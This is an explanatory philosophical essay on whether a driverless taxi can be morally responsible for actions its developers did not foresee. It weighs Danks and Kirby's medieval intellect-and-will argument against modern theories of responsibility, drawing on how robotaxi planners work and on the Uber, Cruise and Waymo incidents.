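# Can a self-driving taxi be morally responsible for an action its developers did not anticipate?

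## The taxi at the crosswalk and the conditions for blame

A self-driving taxi is a car that collects and carries passengers with no human driver. Sensors detect the road around it, and software uses their readings to steer, brake and accelerate. Here, "the taxi" means the car and its software together, and "the developer" means the company and the people in it who design, train, test and release the software.

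Much of a self-driving taxi's software comes from machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to large collections of examples, so developers do not write out every manoeuvre in advance. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unravelling responsibility for AI* that such techniques let a system reach its goals without explicit instructions, which makes its outputs more uncertain than those of traditional software. A taxi can therefore do something that none of its developers specified or expected. If that action injures someone, there is no driver to blame. Most philosophers and lawyers who write on the subject look instead to the people and companies behind the machine, but a few have considered blaming the machine itself.

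One argument for doing so comes from the philosopher David Danks and the computer scientist Mike Kirby (2024), in *Medieval theology has an old take on a new problem*, an essay for the commentary site The Conversation. They describe a taxi with no passengers that parks itself in a lot, which reduces congestion and air pollution. Someone then hails the taxi, and on the way to the pickup it strikes a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Danks and Kirby ask who or what deserves praise for the parking and blame for the injuries.

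For Danks and Kirby, responsibility depends on where the taxi's behaviour at the crosswalk came from. If the developer explicitly wrote down how the taxi should behave around crosswalks, the developer is responsible. But if the crosswalk had unusual paint, or the taxi had learned something from its data other than what the developer intended, they write that "the taxi selected an unexpected option – and so the taxi is responsible."

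Behind this contrast stands a theory they take from Christian theologians of the 13th and 14th centuries, on which the intellect supplies possible actions and the will chooses among them. The theologians wanted to know how people could be responsible for what they do if an all-knowing God had designed them. Danks and Kirby put the developer in God's place and the taxi in ours, while granting that the two relationships are not exactly alike. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

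1. An agent's intellect supplies the possible actions in a situation, and its will selects among them.
2. An agent is morally responsible for an action to the extent that its will settled the action. If the intellect left only one possibility, the agent is not responsible, and whoever supplied the intellect may be.
3. The developer supplies the taxi's intellect, by choosing and building its learning methods and its capacities to respond.
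4. When the taxi meets a situation it was not explicitly programmed for, or acts on something the developer did not mean it to learn, its intellect leaves more than one action open.
5. The taxi selects one of the open actions, and this selection is the work of a will.
6. So the action is due mainly to the taxi's will.
7. So the taxi is morally responsible for the action.

Danks and Kirby state their conclusion more confidently than the steps that lead to it. They write that an AI system will "seem" to have a will, and they keep "will" and "intellect" in quotation marks when applying the words to machines. They support step 4 by saying that the intellect almost never completely determines the system's behaviour "from the designer's perspective". That qualification matters because a developer may be unable to tell what the taxi will do even when the code and sensor readings allow only one action.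 Step 7 also does not follow directly from step 6. If an action is due *mainly* to the taxi, the developer could still bear part of the responsibility, and Danks and Kirby introduce the comparison as a way to think about how a system and its designers might share responsibility.

They raise some of the best objections themselves. They say systems like the taxi are essentially deterministic, because code and incoming sensor data determine what the system does, even when observers struggle to predict it. It seems odd to morally judge a machine that had no choice.

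The strength of this objection depends on an old dispute about human free will. Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. Some philosophers infer that if determinism is true, our actions are not really up to us, since we control neither the remote past nor the laws. Compatibilists hold that free will or moral responsibility can exist even if earlier causes determine every action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Responsibility* traces this view from the Stoics through Hobbes and Hume to the 20th century. Its early defenders distinguished being caused to choose something from being forced to do it against one's choice. On their account, a man who stays at home because he wants to is free, whatever caused him to want it, while a man in chains is not. Critics replied that people who are brainwashed or in the grip of a compulsive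 desire also do what they choose, yet do not seem free, so an adequate theory must also address what kind of agent is choosing. For a compatibilist, then, the fact that code determines the taxi's behaviour does not settle whether the taxi can be morally responsible.

The second reservation is more serious. Most philosophers who accept that a determined agent can be responsible also think the agent needs certain capacities, and Danks and Kirby concede that self-driving taxis "almost certainly lack" some of them, such as the ability to shape their own values. If those philosophers are right, step 2 is false as it stands, because a will that merely selects among options is not enough. Danks and Kirby doubt the modern theories because they seem to leave nobody responsible for what the AI does, so they go back to medieval ones. That is not a strong reason, since a theory can hold that neither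 the taxi nor the developer deserves blame, just as people accept that nobody is to blame for a landslide.

Danks and Kirby do not agree about what should follow if the taxi is responsible, and they leave open whether the company is liable and whether someone should update the code. In the University of Virginia's *Q&A*, an interview from 2026, Danks argues that companies that create AI systems should bear some accountability when the systems fail, and names product liability law as one route. Danks fears that humans will otherwise become permanent scapegoats, like a radiologist who must sign off on every AI diagnosis without the time to check it. Danks also suggests that AI systems may need some form of legal personhood, as corporations have in the United States, so that they can carry insurance or own property that could be seized as compensation. Danks's team is currently studying when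 an AI should be "blamed" and what that would involve, according to *Data Science Faculty Awarded Fellowships to Advance Ethical AI*, from the University of Virginia School of Data Science. Insurance does not settle that question, because a taxi could hold a policy that pays the pedestrian's hospital bills without deserving any blame for the injuries.

### Three kinds of responsibility in one crash

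A real crash shows how much the meanings of "responsible" can differ. In 2018 a self-driving Uber vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. It carried a safety driver whose job was to take over if the automation failed.

The vehicle was causally responsible for the death, which means only that it helped bring the death about. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The vehicle's failure to stop passes this test, and so may the safety driver's failure to intervene and an engineering decision made long before. Storms and earthquakes can pass it too. Causing an outcome is not enough to make someone blameworthy for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who flips a switch and causes an explosion, but may not be blameworthy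 for it if there was no reason to expect one.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo a penalty. In Arizona the safety driver, the only party held criminally liable, pleaded guilty to endangerment. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, recounts that Uber's self-driving unit faced no charge and settled the family's civil case out of court. The vehicle could not be liable because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. Someone who did nothing morally wrong can also be liable. An employer may have to pay for an employee's negligence, and under strict product liability a manufacturer may have to pay for a defect that reasonable care would not have caught.

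To be morally responsible is to be a fitting target of praise or blame. Porter and colleagues have no doubt that the safety driver was negligent. They still consider this a case of one person bearing liability that others should have shared, given the well-documented engineering failures behind the crash. If they are right, the legal and moral answers differed.

Danks and Kirby's conclusion that the taxi is responsible is interesting only if "responsible" means morally responsible. If it meant that the taxi caused the injury, nobody would dispute it, and the developer's expectations would be irrelevant. If it meant that the taxi is liable, it would be false under present law. *The AI responsibility dilemma*, a direct reply to their essay, treats the taxi as a possible bearer of causal responsibility only.

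In 1996, the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished two sides of moral responsibility. He was answering Susan Wolf, who had criticised theories that hold people responsible for whatever comes from their own values. Wolf objected that these theories ignore how people got those values. If someone's values are the product of a traumatic childhood, she argued, tracing a cruel act to them gives only a superficial kind of responsibility. Watson replied that tracing an act to a person's values is not superficial, but that there is more to responsibility than this.

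A person is responsible for an action in the attributability sense when the action is her own and reflects on her. In the philosopher Neil Levy's summary of Watson, the action expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. She is responsible in the accountability sense when other people may fairly demand an answer from her, blame her or punish her. Because blame and punishment are burdens, accountability raises questions of fairness that attributability does not. If a man's upbringing made it overwhelmingly hard to learn respect for others and he acts cruelly, the cruelty is attributable to him, but it may be unfair to hold him as accountable as someone with an easier start. T. M. Scanlon and other "attributionists" don't accept this division. They think that once an action is attributable to an agent in the right way, others may blame the agent for it.

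Attributability and accountability would require different things of the taxi. The collision would be attributable to the taxi only if it showed something about what the taxi values, and not merely that its software failed to classify some paint. The taxi would be accountable only if the injured pedestrian could fairly demand an answer from it and there were some point in doing so. Porter and colleagues hold that accountability requires attributability, and also that the agent fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care or respect. Danks and Kirby do not use these terms, but their step from "due to its will" to "responsible" sounds like attributability, while their opening question, about who deserves blame, also concerns accountability.

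### Porter's four conditions

*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) sets out four conditions for moral responsibility that are normally each necessary and jointly sufficient. The last two go back to Aristotle, who thought we can rightly praise or blame people for what they do under their own control and not in ignorance.

- Agential capacity: the agent can reason well enough, and has the right psychological characteristics, to be responsible for anything at all. The taxi would have to be able to respond to moral reasons and to recognise itself as something that others might resent or thank.
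- Causal contribution: the agent was a factor in the outcome, though not necessarily the main one. The taxi would have to have helped bring about the injury, and it plainly did.
- Control: what happened was up to the agent, in that the agent's own responses to reasons governed the action. The taxi would have to be able to recognise a reason to act otherwise, such as a person in the road, and to act on it as a reason.
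- Knowledge: the agent was aware of what it was doing and could foresee the likely consequences. The taxi would have to have known, or be something that should have known, that it was putting a person at risk.

An agent that fails either of the first two conditions is exempt, which means it was never a candidate for blame. Infants and animals are exempt because they lack the capacity. An agent that fails the control or knowledge condition can be a candidate for blame in general but is excused in this case.

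Excuses pose a problem for Danks and Kirby's example. If a human driver failed to recognise a crosswalk because someone had painted it strangely, the driver would offer the paint as an excuse, and we might accept it, depending on how strange it was and how visible the pedestrian was. In the argument about the taxi, however, the same paint is what makes the taxi responsible. An unfamiliar situation may well reduce the developer's responsibility, but it is much less clear why it should increase the taxi's, since whoever is acting in an unfamiliar situation usually understands it less well.

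Most of the dispute about machines, though, concerns the first condition. Porter reports a consensus that autonomous systems lack the required capacity, but people give different reasons, such as that these systems are not conscious or cannot suffer from punishment. Porter and colleagues add another, that AI systems "cannot choose not to act as they do." A compatibilist would find this incomplete, because if determinism is true, there is a sense in which no human being can choose otherwise either. The reason then works only if people have some ordinary power of choice that is compatible with determinism and that the taxi lacks.

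If the taxi is exempt, and its developers have an excuse because they could neither control nor foresee what it did, there is a responsibility gap, meaning that someone seems to deserve blame for the harm but nobody meets the conditions for it. Porter grants that developers can lack control and knowledge in this way but denies that a gap follows, because some responsibility traces back to the people who chose to hand the task to the machine. Danks and Kirby would hold the taxi itself responsible. That requires the taxi to have the capacity described in Porter's first condition, and doing something unexpected doesn't show that it does, since toddlers also do unexpected things without having that capacity.

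## How a driverless taxi comes to do something nobody expected

Danks and Kirby's argument includes the engineering claim that when a taxi meets an oddly painted crosswalk, its design leaves more than one action open and the taxi selects one. Whether that is true depends on what the software does between recording the paint and either braking or failing to brake.

### One decision, step by step

Two posts from Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, describe how a working robotaxi gets from sensor readings to an action. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) are partly advertising, but they set out the main stages clearly.

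A decision starts with sensor data. Waymo's cars carry cameras, radar and lidar. Lidar uses laser light to measure distances and capture the three-dimensional shape of the surroundings, cameras pick up street signs and the colours of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. The software also uses a detailed map, which could matter at our crosswalk because the map may include the crosswalk even if its paint is unlike anything in the training examples.

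From these inputs the software builds a model of the scene. A neural network, which is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted in training, combines the readings over time into a set of objects with positions and properties. A second, slower network looks at the camera images for rare situations. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, but this network can send a signal that prompts the taxi to turn around or take another route. Waymo says networks of this kind are too slow to control the car in real time, so they only supply hints. (Some experimental driving models also write out their reasoning in words.)

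The next stage predicts how other road users will move and generates possible paths for the taxi. The planner is the part of the software that proposes these paths and selects one. Waymo does not explain in its posts how its planner selects a path, but *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that several research systems use. The software generates a varied set of paths that the car could physically follow, a cost function scores each one, and the planner takes the path with the best score. The cost function is learned, so training shapes the scores and engineers do not write them individually.

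Before the car follows the path, a separate validation layer checks it. According to Waymo, this layer compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any that breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer also uses machine learning. A dangerous path at the odd crosswalk would have to get through two pieces of software, which could still happen if both relied on the same mistaken reading of the scene.

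Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are instead developing "end-to-end" networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Hu and colleagues argue in favor of this approach that perception errors grow as they pass through a chain of separate modules, and that hand-written rules often break down in complicated traffic. They argue against it that networks which turn images straight into actions are hard to interpret and unreliable in situations that were rare in training. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar. Axios points out that this view also suits a company with a long head start, and that the debate is not over.

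A planner that scores a list of possible paths fits Danks and Kirby's division between intellect and will fairly well. But some of the systems that Hu and colleagues describe compute a single set of steering, throttle and brake values without listing alternatives. A taxi using one of these systems could surprise its developer just as badly at a crosswalk without having selected among options.

### When the learning happens

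One of Danks and Kirby's cases is a taxi that has learned something its developer did not intend. Waymo's description of its own system does not fit the picture of a car that picks up a bad habit on its rounds, as a human driver might.

Waymo trains its driving software in two loops. The first uses reinforcement learning, in which the software drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. The second uses records from taxis on real roads. A separate program, the Critic, flags poor driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives and trains the software on them. The company then tests the new version in simulation and releases it only when its safety process finds no unreasonable risk. The largest models are too big to run in a car, so Waymo also trains smaller models to reproduce their behavior. Neither of Waymo's posts describes a car that changes its own network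 during a trip.

If a Waymo taxi has learned the wrong thing about crosswalks, it did so before release, in training that the company designed and ran. The company had a chance to find the mistake in testing. Every car running the same release would have the same mistake.

A taxi that kept learning from its own trips would be a better example for Danks and Kirby. Two such cars could leave the factory identical and behave differently a year later. If one then hit a pedestrian, the developer would never have tested that exact version, but someone would still have decided to release a car that changes its own behavior.

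Testing before release can include situations no car has encountered. Waymo's simulator, the Waymo World Model, generates camera and lidar data for scenes its fleet has never observed, including a tornado, an elephant and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Engineers can request a scene by describing it in ordinary language. An oddly painted crosswalk would presumably be easy to request, but a person or an automated search would first have to identify it as something to test.

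### A crosswalk with invented numbers

This example and its figures are made up. A person is standing near a crosswalk, and the taxi's planner compares driving on with braking. The developers have set a penalty of 1,000 for a collision and 1 for needless braking. A learned network estimates the probability *p* that driving on will lead to a collision.

The expected penalty for driving on is 1,000 × *p*, where *p* is the probability of a collision if the taxi doesn't brake. The expected penalty for braking is 1 × (1 − *p*), because braking is needless only if there would have been no collision. This assumes that braking always prevents the collision. The planner selects the action with the lower expected penalty.

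| Crosswalk | Estimated collision risk | Expected cost of driving on | Expected cost of braking | Selected path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary paint | 0.05 | 50 | 0.95 | Brake |
| Odd paint | 0.0005 | 0.5 | 0.9995 | Drive on |

The planner chooses to drive on when the estimated risk falls below 1 in 1,001. In training, people near white stripes often stepped into the road, so the network gives a high estimate at an ordinary crosswalk. The other crosswalk is painted as a mural, and the network's estimate there is a hundred times lower. If the pedestrian is just as likely to step out, the real risk is still 0.05 and driving on has a real expected cost of 50, so the planner has chosen the much worse path by the developers' measure.

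The taxi's rule of driving on at painted murals followed from two costs the developers set, a comparison they wrote and the training examples they chose. Nobody wrote the rule itself, and the developers might be astonished to see the taxi follow it. But once the estimate is 0.0005, the comparison can have only one result. The taxi had options in the sense that both paths were on the planner's list, but nothing in the software left the choice between them open.

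The planner also gave a collision the same weight at both crosswalks. The change in paint affected only its estimate of the danger. If those weights are the nearest thing the taxi has to values, its values stayed the same, and the error looks more like a driver's failure to notice a hazard than like indifference to the pedestrian.

The developers could prevent this mistake by raising the penalty for a collision to 10,000. Driving on at the mural would then carry an expected penalty of 5, and the taxi would brake. But it would also brake for every risk above about 1 in 10,000, so it might stop unnecessarily for much of the trip. The developers could instead add a fixed rule to the validation layer that makes the taxi slow down whenever the map shows a crosswalk and the lidar detects a person beside it. That rule would work even if the network's estimate stayed wrong, because it doesn't use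 the estimate.

### Four sources of surprise

Odd paint is an unfamiliar input, one that gives the sensors something unlike the training examples and leads the learned parts of the software to make a poor estimate. Things that people find ordinary can also be unfamiliar to the software. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation into Waymo taxis that allegedly entered construction zones, drove into flooded streets and froze together during a citywide power outage. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company issued a recall in November 2026 after its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, and that it is keeping them off freeways until it has a final fix. Unusual road layouts are an obvious possible cause, though lists of incidents do not establish why each one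 happened.

A taxi can also follow a learned proxy, which is a pattern that matched the right behaviour in training but isn't what the developer meant it to follow. The classic study is *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine. Imitation learning trains a program to copy recordings of an expert. In the paper's main illustration, the recordings show a human driver's view of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A program can match these recordings very well by braking when the light is on, but it is then treating an effect of braking as the reason to brake. When it drives by itself, it may not brake for a pedestrian, because the light is off. If the developers cover the dashboard, the program has to rely on the road.

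De Haan and colleagues found the same problem in simple control tasks and in Atari video games, where they displayed the player's previous action on the screen. Programs that saw this extra information tended to play worse than programs that did not, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they were learning why the expert acted. The researchers addressed this by training for many possible sets of relevant inputs, then narrowing these down by letting the program act or by asking an expert.

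Developers have since changed how they train driving software. Waymo says that replaying recorded drives is not enough because the recorded traffic doesn't react to the software, so the company tests in simulations where the traffic does react. A program that waited for its own brake light would soon crash its simulated car. Software could still learn subtler proxies, and Hu and colleagues still list sensitivity to conditions that differ from training among the weaknesses of models that map images directly to actions.

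The error at the mural might also involve a proxy. If the network has learned to estimate risk mainly from white stripes, and gives little weight to the person, it will still do well in every test at an ordinary crosswalk. The developers could check this by showing it an empty crosswalk and a person on bare asphalt. A network that relies on the stripes would give a high risk estimate for the first and a low one for the second. A network confused only by the mural would get both right.

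A driverless taxi can also do something unexpected when its parts each work as designed but interact in a way nobody foresaw. Testing each part separately will not reveal such an interaction. This can happen in software written entirely by hand, so an unanticipated action does not have to involve machine learning.

A taxi that uses random sampling can act differently in the same situation. Some of the planners that Hu and colleagues describe begin with random noise and refine it step by step into a path. Different noise may produce a different path, and a dangerous one might appear once in thousands of runs. Computers usually generate this noise from a starting number by a fixed procedure, so engineers who saved that number and the sensor data could often reproduce the decision exactly. None of the official accounts of the three cases below attributes anything to random sampling.

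### Uber's changing labels

In the 2018 Uber crash, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night, where there was no crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the vehicle's software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At about 45 miles per hour, the car was then more than 300 feet away from her. The software classified her first as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and as a bicyclist. It tracked her until the crash but did not correctly predict her path or slow the car for her.

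The software used these labels to predict where she would go. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI & Accountability* quotes the AI researcher Neil Lawrence explaining that vehicles and bicycles travel with the traffic, while pedestrians walk across it. *Blind Spot*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, adds that the software reset its tracking each time the label changed. It therefore kept discarding the evidence that she was moving steadily into the vehicle's path. About 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to swerve around her as though she were standing still.

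This was mainly a case of unfamiliar input. A person on foot beside a bicycle fitted none of the software's labels well, and Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, reports that Uber had not programmed the system to react to people crossing outside a crosswalk. Two reasonable rules also interacted: the software changed a label when better evidence arrived, and it started a new track for a newly identified object. Together, these rules left it with almost no history of someone it had been detecting for several seconds.

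Uber's developers had, however, chosen what the vehicle would do in the last second before impact, even if they had not foreseen the encounter with Herzberg. When the software determined that a collision was imminent, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake hard. The NTSB explains that Uber's design ruled out emergency braking that could lessen a crash but not avoid it, and relied on the safety driver instead. The driver was looking down towards a phone that was streaming a television show. *Blind Spot* says that the developers had disabled the system's emergency manoeuvres because these were known to behave erratically.

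Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified her correctly and begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). This suggests that the sensors had supplied enough information and that the fault lay in what the software did with it. It doesn't show that Uber's engineers should have anticipated the problem, because Uber already knew about the crash when it revised the software.

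### Cruise's pullover

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then the robotaxi subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco whom another car had just struck. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her along the road. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering firm Exponent.

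The pedestrian entered a crosswalk on the far side of an intersection after the light had turned green for cars. During the 2.6 seconds she spent in the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up by 8 miles per hour. Its learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. As in the invented example, the car drove on because it estimated the risk to be low, and here the estimate was correct, since she did leave the lane. Koopman notes that the manoeuvre still seems to conflict with California's rules, which require drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk.

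She then stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way, and a human-driven Nissan hit her at 21.7 miles per hour. The Cruise software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for one. After the Nissan hit her, the software lost track of her and classified her as a pedestrian only intermittently. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. According to Exponent's analysis, braking at that moment would have avoided contact. The car braked later, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped.

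Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that a collision detection subsystem was designed to choose, after a crash, between pulling over out of traffic and staying put, depending on features such as the impact's location and apparent severity. This time the subsystem misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car and commanded a pullover. After standing still for about a twentieth of a second, the car dragged the pedestrian roughly 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. It stopped early only because her body made a wheel slip, which the software registered as a problem with the car's motion. Her legs were visible to one of the cameras throughout.

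Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman puts the case under "functional insufficiencies", where a system has no implementation defect but its design is not good enough for the situations it meets. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, and of the three cases this is the best example of a safety feature causing harm because another part gave it wrong information. However, the parts did not all work quite properly, because the collision detector gave a wrong answer when it met an unfamiliar input, a person low on the ground and partly hidden from the lidar by the car's own body. A mapping error also contributed to the car starting to move.

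It is debatable how unfamiliar the situation was. Cruise staff dismissed the idea that the car should have kept track of this pedestrian as an "insane hypothetical", but the investigators thought that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved. They also concluded that an attentive driver who had felt the impact would not have driven on without checking. Cruise estimated that its software could cause a similar collision, with a risk of serious injury, once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. The company recalled the software on 950 vehicles and developed an update that it said would have kept the car where it was.

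### Waymo's school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo taxi in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and down the other side past the stop arm. The federal car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation the following month. In its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged that similar incidents had probably happened before.

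Waymo explained the cause that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features that keep the taxi from obstructing priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a taxi waiting at a school bus as an obstruction to the bus or to another priority vehicle, and the older features then moved the taxi out of the way. Those features had not produced this behaviour before the release.

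Of the three cases, this one shows an unforeseen interaction most clearly. Keeping out of a bus's way and improving predictions are both sensible aims, but together they sent taxis past children at a bus stop. In its report, Waymo uses the language of deliberation, writing that the system "reasoned that it should proceed". The remedy was an ordinary software change, after which getting out of another vehicle's way no longer took priority over waiting for the bus.

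Waymo recalled 3,067 systems and estimated that 100% of them had the defect. Any will behind the car's action in Atlanta would therefore have been shared by more than 3,000 cars, and Waymo would have changed it in all of them when it replaced their software between 5 and 17 November 2025. The company knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the defect and of no collisions.

The violations continued after the update, and at least one of them followed a wrong answer from a human assistant. On 12 January 2026 in Austin, Texas, an empty Waymo taxi was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reports that the taxi's software sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No",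 and the taxi drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It is also investigating another incident in Austin on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the 2025 update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the violations NHTSA had identified came after Waymo reported that the update was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Austin's school district has documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Until NHTSA publishes its findings, nobody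 outside the company can say whether the later violations come from the interaction that Waymo described, human assistants' mistakes, or something else.

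## Will as choosing among the options that reason leaves open

In The Conversation, Danks and Kirby use an umbrella to explain the difference between intellect and will. On a rainy day, a person can work out by intellect that she should take an umbrella, but not which one. Choosing the red one instead of the blue one is an act of will. Danks and Kirby compare intellect to computer code because two people who reason about the same situation can reach the same conclusion. The two people may still choose different umbrellas.

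On this model, people are more responsible for an action the more their will contributed to it. If the intellect fixes the action completely, the person bears no responsibility, though the theologians were very cautious about assigning it to God. The person is fully responsible if the intellect imposes no constraints, and most actions fall between these extremes. Parents, judges and monarchs also narrow what a person can do, much as users, managers and regulators constrain an AI system.

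The umbrella example is an odd model for blame, because the will settles only the colour, and nobody deserves blame for choosing a colour. If the red umbrella belongs to a neighbour, it matters which one she takes, but only because there is a reason against taking the red one, which her intellect should have recognised. If the will chooses only among the options that reason leaves open, it will mostly settle things that don't matter, which is a much smaller role than the theologians gave it.

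### What Aquinas, Scotus and Ockham held

Thomas Aquinas (c. 1225–1274), a Dominican friar, divided choosing between reason and will. In *Of Free-will*, part of his *Summa Theologiae*, he writes that choice has two parts: we judge one thing preferable to another, and our appetite accepts that judgement. The will is a rational appetite, a capacity to want what one understands to be good. *Aquinas on Free Will and Intellectual Determinism* (Hoffmann and Michon, 2017) gives the example of someone with gluten intolerance who craves a beer but rationally wants to avoid it. We use reason to compare the options. Aquinas says in *Question 13. Choice* (New Advent) that choice presupposes a comparison but does not consist in one.

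Animals also take one thing over another, so Aquinas has to explain what makes human choice free. A sheep that sees a wolf judges by instinct that it should flee, and it can reach no other judgement. A person can compare options and, in practical matters, can reach different judgements about them, because anything short of perfect happiness is good in some respects and lacking in others.

Scholars disagree about how much Aquinas's theory leaves for the will to decide. Some of his early critics, such as Henry of Ghent, thought that in this theory, reason's final judgement fixes the choice. Wang (2008), in *The Indetermination of Reason and the Role of the Will*, offers a reading much closer to Danks and Kirby's, in which reason often reaches several conclusions at once and the will settles on one. Some of Wang's examples are as trivial as the umbrella, such as choosing between an apple and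 a pear. Others have serious reasons on each side, such as whether to surrender to the police or flee into lifelong exile, or whether to forgive someone or hate them. In these cases, a person who acts on the reasons for one side takes a stand on what matters.

Hoffmann and Michon locate the freedom in the reasoning itself. Someone who needs to get from Boston to New York quickly concludes that she should fly. Then she remembers that she also wants to save money, and decides to drive. Or she thinks that she should spend more time with her family, and stays at home. Her earlier premises are still true, but she has added another goal, and there is no complete list of the goals she might add. Hoffmann and Michon contrast this with technical reasoning, which works within a fixed set of goals and can force a conclusion. A doctor working out how to save a patient reasons technically, but an army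 doctor who asks whether to leave a patient because others need her more is no longer reasoning only as a doctor.

John Duns Scotus (c. 1266–1308), a Franciscan, gave the will more independence. According to *Part V*, Nielsen's (2007) blog post on his theory, Scotus divided all active powers into natures, which act necessarily, and wills, which determine themselves. He held that at the very moment a person wills one thing, willing the opposite remains a real possibility. He attributed this openness to the will's "superabundant sufficiency", meaning that it has more than enough power to will either option by itself, without an outside push.

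The English Franciscan William of Ockham (c. 1287–1347) thought freedom was the power to accept or reject whatever reason dictates. Riccardo Fedriga explains in *Safeguarding Free Will* (Fedriga and Michałowska, 2022) that this "freedom of indifference" means a person can know that something is evil and choose it anyway, not that the person is undecided. Ockham thought that people who could not go against their own reason could not sin. He also thought that no argument could prove we have this freedom, and that we know of it only from the experience of ignoring what reason dictates.

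In Danks and Kirby's short version, the will selects from what the intellect leaves open. Scotus and Ockham thought the will could also depart from the intellect's final judgement. Aquinas probably did not, but on Wang's reading and on Hoffmann and Michon's, reason leaves choices open because goods differ in kind, not because it ranks two options equally. The short version also makes intellect and will sound like two components, one feeding the other. Medieval authors often wrote that way, but Hoffmann and Michon point out that, strictly speaking, it is the person who understands and controls things by means of the intellect. It would therefore not be enough to find a part of the taxi that selects, because the taxi would also have to be someone who selects by means of that part.

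### Looking for the will in the planner

To apply Danks and Kirby's model to a planner that scores possible paths and takes the best one, we have to decide whether the scoring belongs to the intellect or the will.

Suppose that scoring the options belongs to the taxi's will, and that its intellect only lists them. Aquinas would object that comparing options is the work of reason. Even if he is wrong, the developers shaped the scoring as much as they shaped the list, by setting penalties and choosing training examples. They would then have supplied the taxi's will as well as its intellect, and Danks and Kirby would lose their reason for attributing the action to the taxi instead of the developers.

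If the scoring instead belongs to the intellect, the will only has to take the path with the best score. Normally there is only one such path, so the will would have a choice to make only when two paths tied or when the software used random sampling.

The planner works the same way at ordinary and odd crosswalks. In the invented mural example, it compared two expected penalties at each crosswalk, then braked at the white stripes and drove on at the mural. If that comparison was an act of will at the mural, it was also one at the white stripes, and the taxi deserves praise for every routine stop. Danks and Kirby would presumably credit the developer with the routine stops, because the developer wanted them.

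Aquinas discusses machines in his reply to an objection about a hound that follows a stag to a crossroads. The hound sniffs the first two roads, finds no scent, and takes the third without sniffing, as if it had worked out by elimination where the stag went. Aquinas denies that the hound reasons or chooses. In the New Advent text, he writes that an arrow flies straight at its target as though reason guided it, but the reason is the archer's, and the same is true of clocks and all the other "engines" that people build. His evidence about the hound is that animals of the same nature always act in the same way. That claim is doubtful for dogs, but it describes a fleet of taxis running the same software fairly well.

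Hoffmann and Michon's distinction between practical and technical reasoning also counts against the planner having a will. A planner that minimises a fixed set of penalties is at best doing technical reasoning. It cannot decide halfway through a trip that something outside its cost function matters more than collecting the passenger. Scotus and Ockham would require a planner that scored braking as the better path and then drove on regardless, which engineers would treat as a bug.

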